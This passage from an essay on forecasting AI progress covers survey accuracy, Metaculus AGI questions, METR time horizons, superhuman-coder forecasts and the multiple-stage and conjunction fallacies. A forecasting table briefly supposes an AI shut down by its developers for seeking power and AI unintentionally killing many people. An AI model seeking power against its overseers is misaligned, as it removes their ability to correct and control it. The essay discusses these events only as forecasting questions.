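Levermore concluded that the experts were fairly accurate about the pace of progress and slightly better than chance at predicting which areas would move fastest. The evidence on order is weaker than the last row suggests, because he shuffled the dates only once and got an unlucky result. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. By this measure, the experts' opinions about particular tasks improved their score by almost nothing.

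The experts had given eight tasks on his list at least an even chance of being achieved by early 2022. By then, AI had achieved four of these and six of the other 24. The expected tasks were thus twice as likely to have been achieved, but with so few tasks, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The four expected tasks that AI had not achieved were laundry and three kinds of video game. Five of the six it achieved early involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The sixth was generating video.

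This, together with what has happened since, suggests that researchers could often put similar tasks in the right order but were poor at comparing different kinds of task. They correctly expected AI to write a school essay before it proved a publishable theorem, but they didn't foresee that it would do both before it could fold a shirt. Estimating a date for each task separately could not have helped them foresee this.

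The scoring is uncertain. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15, mainly because the criteria are vague. He counted the high school essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months, but another judge might have disagreed. Nobody outside the labs can be sure what a lab could do within a year if it chose to. A milestone may also be unmet because nobody has bothered to try it, which is quite likely for Angry Birds.

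The low response rates may also matter, though Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. When they checked who had replied in 2023, they found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Some of the people missing from the survey worked at the companies that would solve the mathematics problems three years later. They may have had better information about what was coming, but the survey can't show whether they would have given earlier dates.

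## How do forecasters predict each ability separately?

The researchers in Grace's surveys gave each ability its own date. Other forecasters have tried to go further by writing a test for each ability, asking how much one event should change the forecast for another, tracking how fast each ability is improving, or listing what a high test score doesn't measure. These are all forms of decomposition: splitting a forecast into parts, estimating each part and then recombining the estimates.

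### A test for every ability

Metaculus asks its forecasters when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The name suggests a single ability, but the question requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
- answer at least 90% of a set of common-sense questions, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
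- do better than three-quarters of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to a math problem or describe what is happening in the game, so a company can't qualify by putting four separate programs behind one interface.

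When the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, Metaculus's forecast for the same milestone was October 18, 2025. On June 20, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was June 23, 2028. Five weeks later, it was September 3, 2027, with about 1,800 people taking part, and the question was still open.

The forecast slipped by almost two years while AI was improving very quickly, because the question can't resolve until a system meets the last requirement. Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain News. If he was right, the Metaculus date had become a forecast about one 1980s video game. *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for machines to learn because the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Researchers at Uber built a program in 2018 that could explore the whole game, but it needed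 far more than 100 hours of practice. The requirement therefore tests a real weakness of machines, how quickly they learn. But few customers would pay for an AI that meets it, so the delay may be partly because no leading lab has tried very hard.

The other requirements also leave some room for argument. Loebner judges used to ask trick questions about common sense, and Metaculus's staff considered this when interpreting the rules, so GPT-4.5's wins in five-minute chats may not be enough. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a critique of the question, argues that the unified-system rule is weaker than it looks. A developer could train an existing language model further on math problems, common-sense questions and the Atari game. That single network would handle all three and satisfy the wording without being more general than before.

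Writing separate tests was still a good idea, because anyone can check which abilities AI now has. The mistake is publishing only one date for all of them. A reader who sees "weakly general AI: 2027" could easily conclude that machines won't be able to hold a conversation or do high school math until then. Publishing a date for each of the four tests, plus one for when a single system will pass them all, would prevent this.

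Metaculus has a companion question about when the first "general" AI system will arrive, and the median forecast in July 2026 was November 8, 2030. The question's requirements include a longer Turing test, harder tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. Forecasters also give only one date for this question, so nobody can tell how much of the extra three years is due to the robot requirement.

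### Which milestone would change the forecast?

A forecaster can't follow every milestone in AI, and the famous ones may not be the most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for choosing which ones to follow. They applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The method would work equally well for forecasting an AI ability.

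1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named earlier events that would change this estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely.
2. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact criteria.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers narrow the list.
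4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated the chance of the event, and the chance of extinction if the event happened.

The researchers scored each question by the share of the uncertainty about extinction that its answer would be expected to resolve. They measured uncertainty with a standard formula, in which p is the probability:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

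This measure of uncertainty is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. In the example near the start, ability B had a 22% chance of arriving, which gives an uncertainty of 0.760. There was a 60% chance of learning that A had arrived, which would raise B's chance to 30%, and a 40% chance of learning that it hadn't, which would lower B's chance to 10%. The average uncertainty afterward would be 0.716, so learning about A would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about B. If B's chance after A's arrival were 90% instead of 30%, it would remove about 52%.

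These are some of the superforecasters' answers.

| Event | Chance of event | Forecast of extinction multiplied by | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, traveling or using their money by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
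| AI passes the Turing test in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor by 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| AI independently buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

The Turing test was one of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but a machine passing it would hardly have changed these forecasts. Five experts who were more worried about AI also considered the question, and on average they would have become slightly less worried if one did. Overall, the interview questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

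The comparison favored the interviews, because forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest people in their own right. The scores also depend heavily on individual forecasters. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would stop many people from voting or using their money, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question resolved 25% of this person's uncertainty, but about 0.5% on average for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact ranking.

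The study measured how people expected to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will. Metaculus now hosts a follow-up in which anyone can forecast extinction together with four of the most informative events. AI systems may eventually make such forecasts easier to produce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions.

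Under this method, a forecaster interested in household robots looks for events that would change the forecast for loading a dishwasher. A robot reliably handling wet glasses in a stranger's kitchen would probably change it, but another mathematical proof by an AI probably wouldn't.

### A separate trend for each kind of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how fast AI is improving at different kinds of work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

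The calculation resembles the one the manager used to predict an AI's success, but uses the length of a task in place of its difficulty. On METR's software tasks, doubling the length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 200 minutes and about 77% of tasks that take 25 minutes.

In mid-2025, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for programming, science questions and competition math, doubling every two to six months. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put this ability about two years behind the others. In an earlier study of such tasks, more than 75% of the failures researchers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even when the model had planned its steps well.

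METR had to estimate the trend for driving differently, using Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before a person had to take over. It converted these distances into hours at typical speeds. If takeovers happen at random and average one an hour, a car has an even chance of lasting about 42 minutes without one. By this measure, Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months. An ability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in 20 months, so applying the programming trend to cars would have been far too optimistic.

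METR also looked at questions about videos, but couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon. Models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, since finding one fact in an hour-long video doesn't take 60 times as many steps as finding it in a one-minute video. Horizons can vary widely between abilities. METR notes that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years, because a person might need that long to find moves as good as theirs.

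To get a date from a trend, a forecaster must first decide what level of performance is good enough. Completing half of all tasks may be enough for a coding agent, but not for a self-driving taxi. Suppose a car needs help every 10 hours and a company wants it to need help only every 1,000 hours. This hundredfold improvement requires between six and seven doublings, which would take about 11 years at METR's rate for Tesla.

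Yet Tesla was running driverless taxis in three cities by late 2026. Its cars may have improved faster than the old trend, but the company also restricted where they drove and had staff remotely move any that got stuck. METR's data came from owners driving wherever they liked, so the trend measured a broader ability than the one Tesla first sold.

The data have other weaknesses. Owners may have used the system only on roads where they trusted it. METR also had no usable figures from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. Many of the task lengths were estimates. The comparison also left out most of the economy, including management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

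METR (2026) updated its software tasks in January and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The update did not cover driving. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so some could be thousands of times longer than others.

### What a benchmark leaves out

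In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate how long AI would take to get from a high benchmark score to doing a real job. Their work supported AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. They forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could do, but 30 times as fast. It would also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every research engineer.

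They began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had tested both people and models. They first estimated when a model would match the best person given eight hours for each task. They then listed what such a model might still be unable to do, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates. The table shows the medians.

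| What the model still has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work with very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
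| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Close any gaps missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters added about three to six years of progress after a top score, though they expected AI to shorten this by speeding up AI research. Someone who assumed that a model with a top score could do the job would put zero in every row.

Each estimate had a wide range. Lifland, for example, thought a model would probably need between 0.8 and 45 months to manage without clear instructions and tests. A simulation ran thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every gap and recording when the last one closed. Lifland and Jurkovic made the gaps tend to be long or short together, because whatever makes one hard to close is likely to affect the others. In April 2025, this method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic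 and 2032 for FutureSearch.

A computational physicist who examined the code published a long critique that summer. The critic complained that the report showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. Instead, the forecasters had entered their own, rather different dates for when a model would reach the top score. The critic also objected that nobody could check the gaps, because they were guesses about a technology that didn't exist.

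The most striking objection was to an assumption about time horizons. In some runs of the simulation, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, however short it starts. This mattered most in a simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside the list of gaps. When somebody changed its starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still only 2035.

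Lifland and his AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the report should have explained its use of judgment more clearly, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. But they called their model the least bad one available, and defended estimating factors without data because leaving out an important factor is also an assumption.

They were right that a forecaster can't avoid judgment here, but later changes supported the critic's doubts about the model's precision. Lifland had already revised it in May 2025, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. The authors later found a coding error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the model used a speedup of 3.06 when it should have used 1.87. The error had shifted the median by about nine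 months, longer than most of the gaps on Lifland's list.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model*, which extends METR's trend in software and separately estimates "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The new model forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up the work less before then. The original forecast had carefully separated the missing abilities, but it depended heavily on a speedup that affected all of them.

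In 2026 the group began to favor another measure, how much AI was already speeding up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled their speed, and that full automation would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. He thought the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation is much easier to check than the list of gaps, but it still starts from a guess about the current speedup. METR had measured a speedup of only 4% to 20% in a study it thought understated the effect, while Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold speedup.

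### A taxi that drives, talks and loads luggage

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, people in a certain city will be able to hail a taxi that drives itself, holds a useful conversation and loads their luggage. The forecaster's estimates are invented:

- There is a 90% chance that the taxi will drive itself.
- If it does, there is an 80% chance that it will also hold a useful conversation.
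- If it does both, there is a 15% chance that it will also load luggage.

The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.108, or about 11%. Someone who assumed that a taxi clever enough to drive and talk could also lift a suitcase would have estimated 72% or even 90%.

Each number needs its own test and evidence. For driving, the test might be whether anyone in the city can book a ride with nobody at the wheel. Forecasters should raise the 90% if a company gets a permit there, and lower it if regulators impose a ban like California's on freeway rides.

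For conversation, the test might be whether passengers can change their destination, ask about a delay or report a lost phone by talking normally. The technology largely exists, so the main doubt is whether companies will offer it. A successful trial would raise the 80% estimate, and evidence that most passengers prefer a screen would lower it.

For luggage, the forecaster should look for a robot that can load hundreds of unfamiliar bags at a busy curb without damaging anything or needing help. A video of a robot lifting one suitcase in a laboratory is much weaker evidence. The robot's cost matters too, because most passengers can put their own bags in the trunk in a few seconds. If taxi companies decided to rely on passengers to do this, the forecaster should lower the 15% estimate even if robots were improving quickly.

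| News | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The driverless service opens | 12% |
| The service opens, and its taxis hold useful conversations | 15% |
| Nothing new about driving or conversation, but robot tests raise the luggage estimate to 30% | 22% |

The arrival of a talking driverless taxi should raise the forecast only to 15%. The luggage estimate already assumed that the taxi would drive and talk, so seeing it do both is no reason to raise that estimate. The robot tests change the forecast more because they are evidence about the ability most in doubt.

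AI forecasters also reason in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%, explaining that the biology, the timing, public acceptance and the measurement of colds all had to go right. But its explanation didn't include a separate probability for each, so a reader who learned of a successful vaccine trial would know that the forecast should rise, but not by how much.

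### Does decomposition make forecasts more accurate?

Researchers have tested decomposition mostly on quantities that people don't know. In 1975 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated each quantity directly, while the other answered easier questions that led to it. The second group was more accurate, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

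In a 1994 paper, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong examined more closely when decomposition works. They first reanalyzed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Decomposition had improved accuracy on the nine problems where the answer was an extreme number and people were very uncertain about it, but not on the other six. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

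Suppose someone estimates how many suitcases a city's taxis carry each year by multiplying the number of rides, the share of rides with luggage and the number of bags on each of those rides. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is a big improvement for someone whose direct guess could be wrong by a factor of 100. But a taxi company's manager might be able to guess the total directly to within a factor of two, and would then do better not to split it up.

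This research supports decomposition for some of the numbers in AI forecasts, such as how many hours of practice a robot will need. It is less relevant to probabilities, where the evidence is less encouraging. In 1993 Max Henrion and two colleagues tested whether decomposition improved the probability ranges people gave for quantities they didn't know, and found no gain in accuracy. These questions also had known answers, so people didn't have to predict a new technology.

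The closest evidence about AI comes from Brooks's dated predictions and the surveys of AI researchers. Neither shows how much decomposition helps, because neither compares the same people's forecasts of the same abilities with and without it.

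## When does splitting a forecast into parts mislead?

A forecaster who gives each ability its own probability can still go badly wrong by treating the abilities as independent when a single advance would bring them all. In that case the arrival of one ability is evidence about the rest, and the forecaster ignores it. This is the opposite of the bundling error, which is to assume that abilities must arrive together.

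### Five abilities with one cause

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do each of five office jobs by a certain year: preparing a company's accounts, answering its customers' calls, drafting its contracts, running its payroll and testing its software. If the five are independent, the chance that AI can do all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

But all five may depend on the same thing, such as AI agents that can work for days without losing track of what they are doing. Suppose there is an even chance of such an advance. Each ability has a 90% chance of arriving with it and a 10% chance without it. Each one taken alone is still at 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), but the chance of all five is now

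0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

or about 30%.

| Abilities that arrive | If independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 30% |
| One | 16% | 16% |
| Two | 31% | 4% |
| Three | 31% | 4% |
| Four | 16% | 16% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

Two forecasters could agree on the probability of every ability on the list, yet one might expect two or three of the jobs to be automated while the other expects nearly all or nearly none. In this example, a bundler, who gives the whole package the same 50% probability as each part, overestimates it by a factor of 1.7, while someone who assumes independence underestimates it by a factor of more than nine.

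Multiplying the probabilities works as long as each one assumes that the earlier abilities have arrived. The first ability has a 50% chance of arriving. If it does, the general advance is 90% likely to have happened, which raises the second ability's chance to 82%. The third ability's chance is then 89%, and the last two have chances of about 90% each. The product of all five is again 30%.

The strong general factor in benchmark scores is one reason to expect that the things language models do have shared causes, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a physical task, such as loading a dishwasher, to share those causes.

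### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy and used the funder's definition of transformative AGI, which Sanders paraphrases as AI that does nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to go right by 2043.

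| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| The world massively expands production of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
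| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Some readers objected that the steps depend on one another. Sanders agreed that several were "massively correlated", but replied that the estimates already allowed for this, because each assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. Without that assumption, the figure for chips and electricity would have been much lower than 46%. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not make the simple mistake in the example of the five office jobs.

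Paul Christiano, who had lost the bet on robotaxis, thought the case was "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to happen together. He compared it to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and answering as if each of the five had to be. The total of five dice is above average half the time, but all five dice are above average only one time in 32, or 3%. Using conditional probabilities doesn't help, because four high dice have no effect on the fifth, so the calculation still gives the chance that every die is high instead of the chance that the total is.

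In AI, strong progress on one step can likewise make up for weak progress on another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Very capable AI might manage with today's robot bodies, while weaker AI would need superb ones. Sanders answered that the paper had considered a wide range of possible computing needs and averaged over them. This partly answers the objection for chips, but not for robots, which the paper still treated as a separate requirement.

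Christiano also asked what the 70% for wars meant, and Sanders explained that it was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043. Christiano saw this as one more reason to expect AGI later, and thought the list should also include reasons to expect it sooner. Another commenter suggested that a conflict over Taiwan might speed up AI development, and put the chance of this at perhaps 20% if there was an invasion. Christiano's objection is fair, since the last five steps can only lower the forecast. But even if all five were certain, the forecast would rise only from 0.4% to about 1%, so anyone who expects a much higher figure has to disagree with the estimates for the technology.

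### What the forecast implied about cars

Sanders often cited driverless cars as evidence, because computers were taking longer than teenagers to learn to drive despite billions of dollars of investment. Christiano pointed out that poor algorithms, too little computing power and slow learning would each explain this. If one of them is enough, the cars' slow progress can't be full evidence for all three. A forecaster who counts it in full each time lowers the probabilities of several steps for the same reason, and multiplying those probabilities compounds the mistake.

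He also checked whether the paper's assumptions fitted the cars that already existed:

1. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching a human brain would take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second.
2. By Christiano's reading, they left less than a 15% chance that anyone could do it with 10¹⁷ by 2043.
3. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, that would be 10¹⁶ operations a second for a car.
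4. Existing self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, a hundred times less.

Anyone who held these views should therefore have been shocked to see the cars work at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps the forecast should change. In its defense, he said that the paper's range was very wide, so a similar forecast for driving would have given 10¹⁴ operations about a 10% chance of being enough, making success at that level surprising but not stunning. He also distinguished brittle driving on mapped routes, which might take 0.1% of a brain, from robust driving anywhere, which might take 10%.

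Later events gave some support to both Christiano's argument and Sanders's distinction. Driverless taxis became a business using computers that fit in a car, as Christiano's argument suggested they could. They still have trouble when a road crew moves the cones and still need human help, which fits Sanders's distinction. But companies can sell this brittle kind of driving, which counts against using the whole brain as the standard for automating a job, though less so under a definition that requires AI to do nearly all jobs.

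In 2023, Sanders described what progress in self-driving cars would change his AGI forecast. He would not change it if robotaxis were all over the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere. He would have a strong reason to raise it if the cars quickly learned to drive in new places with unfamiliar signs and rules, and so spread to all countries. Waymo's city-by-city growth in 2026 is closer to the first outcome so far. His criteria are unusually useful because they show how one ability should affect the forecast for the rest.

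### The ten steps after three and a half years

The invention of the algorithms looks much more likely than it did. Sanders already thought in 2023 that forecasts above 60% were reasonable, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance. But the step requires AI that can learn nearly any human task, and AI still can't do that.

AI systems now learn quickly in math and code, where a computer can easily score the results, as in board games. Sanders's example of a hard case was a swimming instructor, who can't practice on thousands of children at once, and nothing since 2023 has made that easier.

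The cost step had the lowest probability, and the early evidence on it is encouraging. According to the paper, efficiency had to improve at least 100,000-fold. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-4. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents with GPT-4o mini, which scored 82% on a broad test of knowledge where GPT-4 had scored 86%. The price had fallen 200-fold in 16 months. But OpenAI's costs may not have fallen as much as its prices, and neither model could do all of a person's job.

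Robotics has advanced least. Sanders doubted that existing robot bodies were good enough for most jobs even under human control, because few companies were paying people to operate them remotely. 1X now plans to have people operate its robots remotely in customers' homes, so at least one company thinks the bodies are worth operating. Large-scale production of a generally useful humanoid is still only planned.

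Chip production and data centers have grown quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta more than doubled their combined capital spending between 2023 and 2025. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI, but most of the twenty years are still to come. If the 30% risk of a war derailing AI was spread evenly over the period, having avoided that so far raises the chance of avoiding it for all twenty years from 70% to only about 75%.

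If the algorithms arrived tomorrow, dividing the 0.4% forecast by the 0.6 probability of that step would raise it to only 0.7%, which is far too small a change. The other estimates assumed that the algorithms would arrive by 2043, not in 2026. Sanders had pointed out that AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn every job, and that an early arrival would be harder to derail. Early algorithms would therefore raise the probability of nearly every later step, but the forecast leaves out this shared cause because it only counts whether each step happens by 2043.

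Sanders and Christiano agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders thought automating half the work at a 400-person lab would be like having 800 people, which would help but leave the lab short of computers for experiments. Christiano expected automated research to bring AGI much sooner. A single belief like this can affect the forecasts for algorithms, costs, robots and chips.

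### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers thought the paper was an example of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits this fallacy by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a figure that is much too small.

His main example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

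Yudkowsky blames several habits for errors like this. When estimating a later stage, people forget to assume that the earlier ones have succeeded, or they try to but don't adjust their estimates enough. People struggle to imagine how different a candidate would look after four unexpected victories. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. For example, Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

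Another habit is giving middling probabilities to steps that are nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, all ten will succeed about 82% of the time. Someone who cautiously gives each step 80% will get 11%. Giving all ten steps about 58% would produce the same answer as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, and giving them all 80% would produce an answer 27 times as high.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. That goes too far, because the rule behind it is a basic law of probability:

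P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Some forecasts that require many things to happen really are improbable. In 1958 a skeptic could have given a modest probability to each of the six things the Navy expected of the perceptron, then multiplied them to get a tiny number. The skeptic would have been right to believe it.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended splitting forecasts into parts after Yudkowsky attacked Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that such worlds are hard to imagine, and that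 this is a reason to take the results less seriously.

Kaufman also noted that businesses use the same arithmetic to estimate how many people will get through every stage of becoming a customer, and that it works fairly well. But businesses can count how many people pass each stage, and there is no comparable data on attempts to build AGI, so the defense is stronger for routine forecasts than for this one.

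In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 10% or 15% would have been an appropriate forecast for Trump. By his account, a low forecast was reasonable, but the chain had made it several times too low. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports Silver's admission that the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model.

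### How the question is split

People can also err in the other direction, through the conjunction fallacy. The probability of two events together can never be higher than the probability of either one, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge it to be higher.

In one of their experiments, 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of an event in the following year. Half considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the rest considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the two events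 can't both happen unless the suspension does.

*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The essay suggests counting the details that futurists add to their predictions. A forecast of a household robot that chats over breakfast, drives the children to school and loads the dishwasher is easier to picture than a forecast that mentions only loading the dishwasher, but it is less likely to come true.

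In 1994 Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, published support theory, which holds that people judge the description of an event instead of the event itself. Spelling out the separate ways it could happen brings more reasons to mind, so the total probability people give it tends to rise. In one experiment, people estimated on average a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

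The true figure was above 90%, so the longer list improved the estimate. But listing the parts also raised people's estimate for unnatural causes, from 32% as a single category to 53% in total when the researchers listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true figure was below 10%, so the longer list made that estimate worse.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the forecaster splits the question. Here are four ways to ask whether a useful household robot will be on sale by 2030.

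| Form of the question | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| A detailed story about the robot and the family that owns it | Raises it |
| A list of companies that might succeed, with a probability for each | Raises it |
| A list of things that might go wrong, with a probability for each | Lowers it |
| A list of steps that must all succeed, with a probability for each | Lowers it |

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the mistake in the second row. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. A forecaster who gives each company 20% because that sounds modest will get 67%.

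Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's last five steps belong in the third row. Together they imply a 62% chance that regulation, AI-caused delays, war, a pandemic or a depression will derail AGI. Someone asked only whether anything would derail it might well have given a lower figure. Kaufman had a similar problem with cryonics. His first estimate included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later reduced them.

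### Checking the answer another way

A forecaster can catch many of these mistakes by also estimating the probability of the whole package directly. It is best to do this before multiplying the probabilities of the parts, because the product is hard to ignore once calculated. The direct estimate should be based on how often comparable packages have arrived on time, since picturing the result vividly will push the estimate up.

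The forecaster should then write down what each part depends on. Several parts may depend on the same thing, such as computing power, a particular training method or continued investment. A shared cause needs its own probability, and the forecaster can estimate the parts with and without it, as in the example of the five office jobs. If stocking a warehouse replaced payroll on that list, it would depend more on robot hands than on better office agents. The other four jobs have a 33% chance of arriving together. If the warehouse job has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 16%, roughly halfway between the two earlier answers.

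If a forecaster's direct estimate is 20% but the probabilities of the parts multiply to 3%, averaging the two would hide the disagreement. The forecaster should instead imagine that every part except the last has already happened, then estimate the probability of the last part. If that estimate is 90% but the chain used 50%, the chain contains a mistake, and the forecaster should check the other parts in the same way. The forecaster should also check whether the package could arrive without one of the listed steps. If neither check changes the estimates, the 3% is probably closer to the truth, and the direct estimate may have relied too much on a persuasive story.
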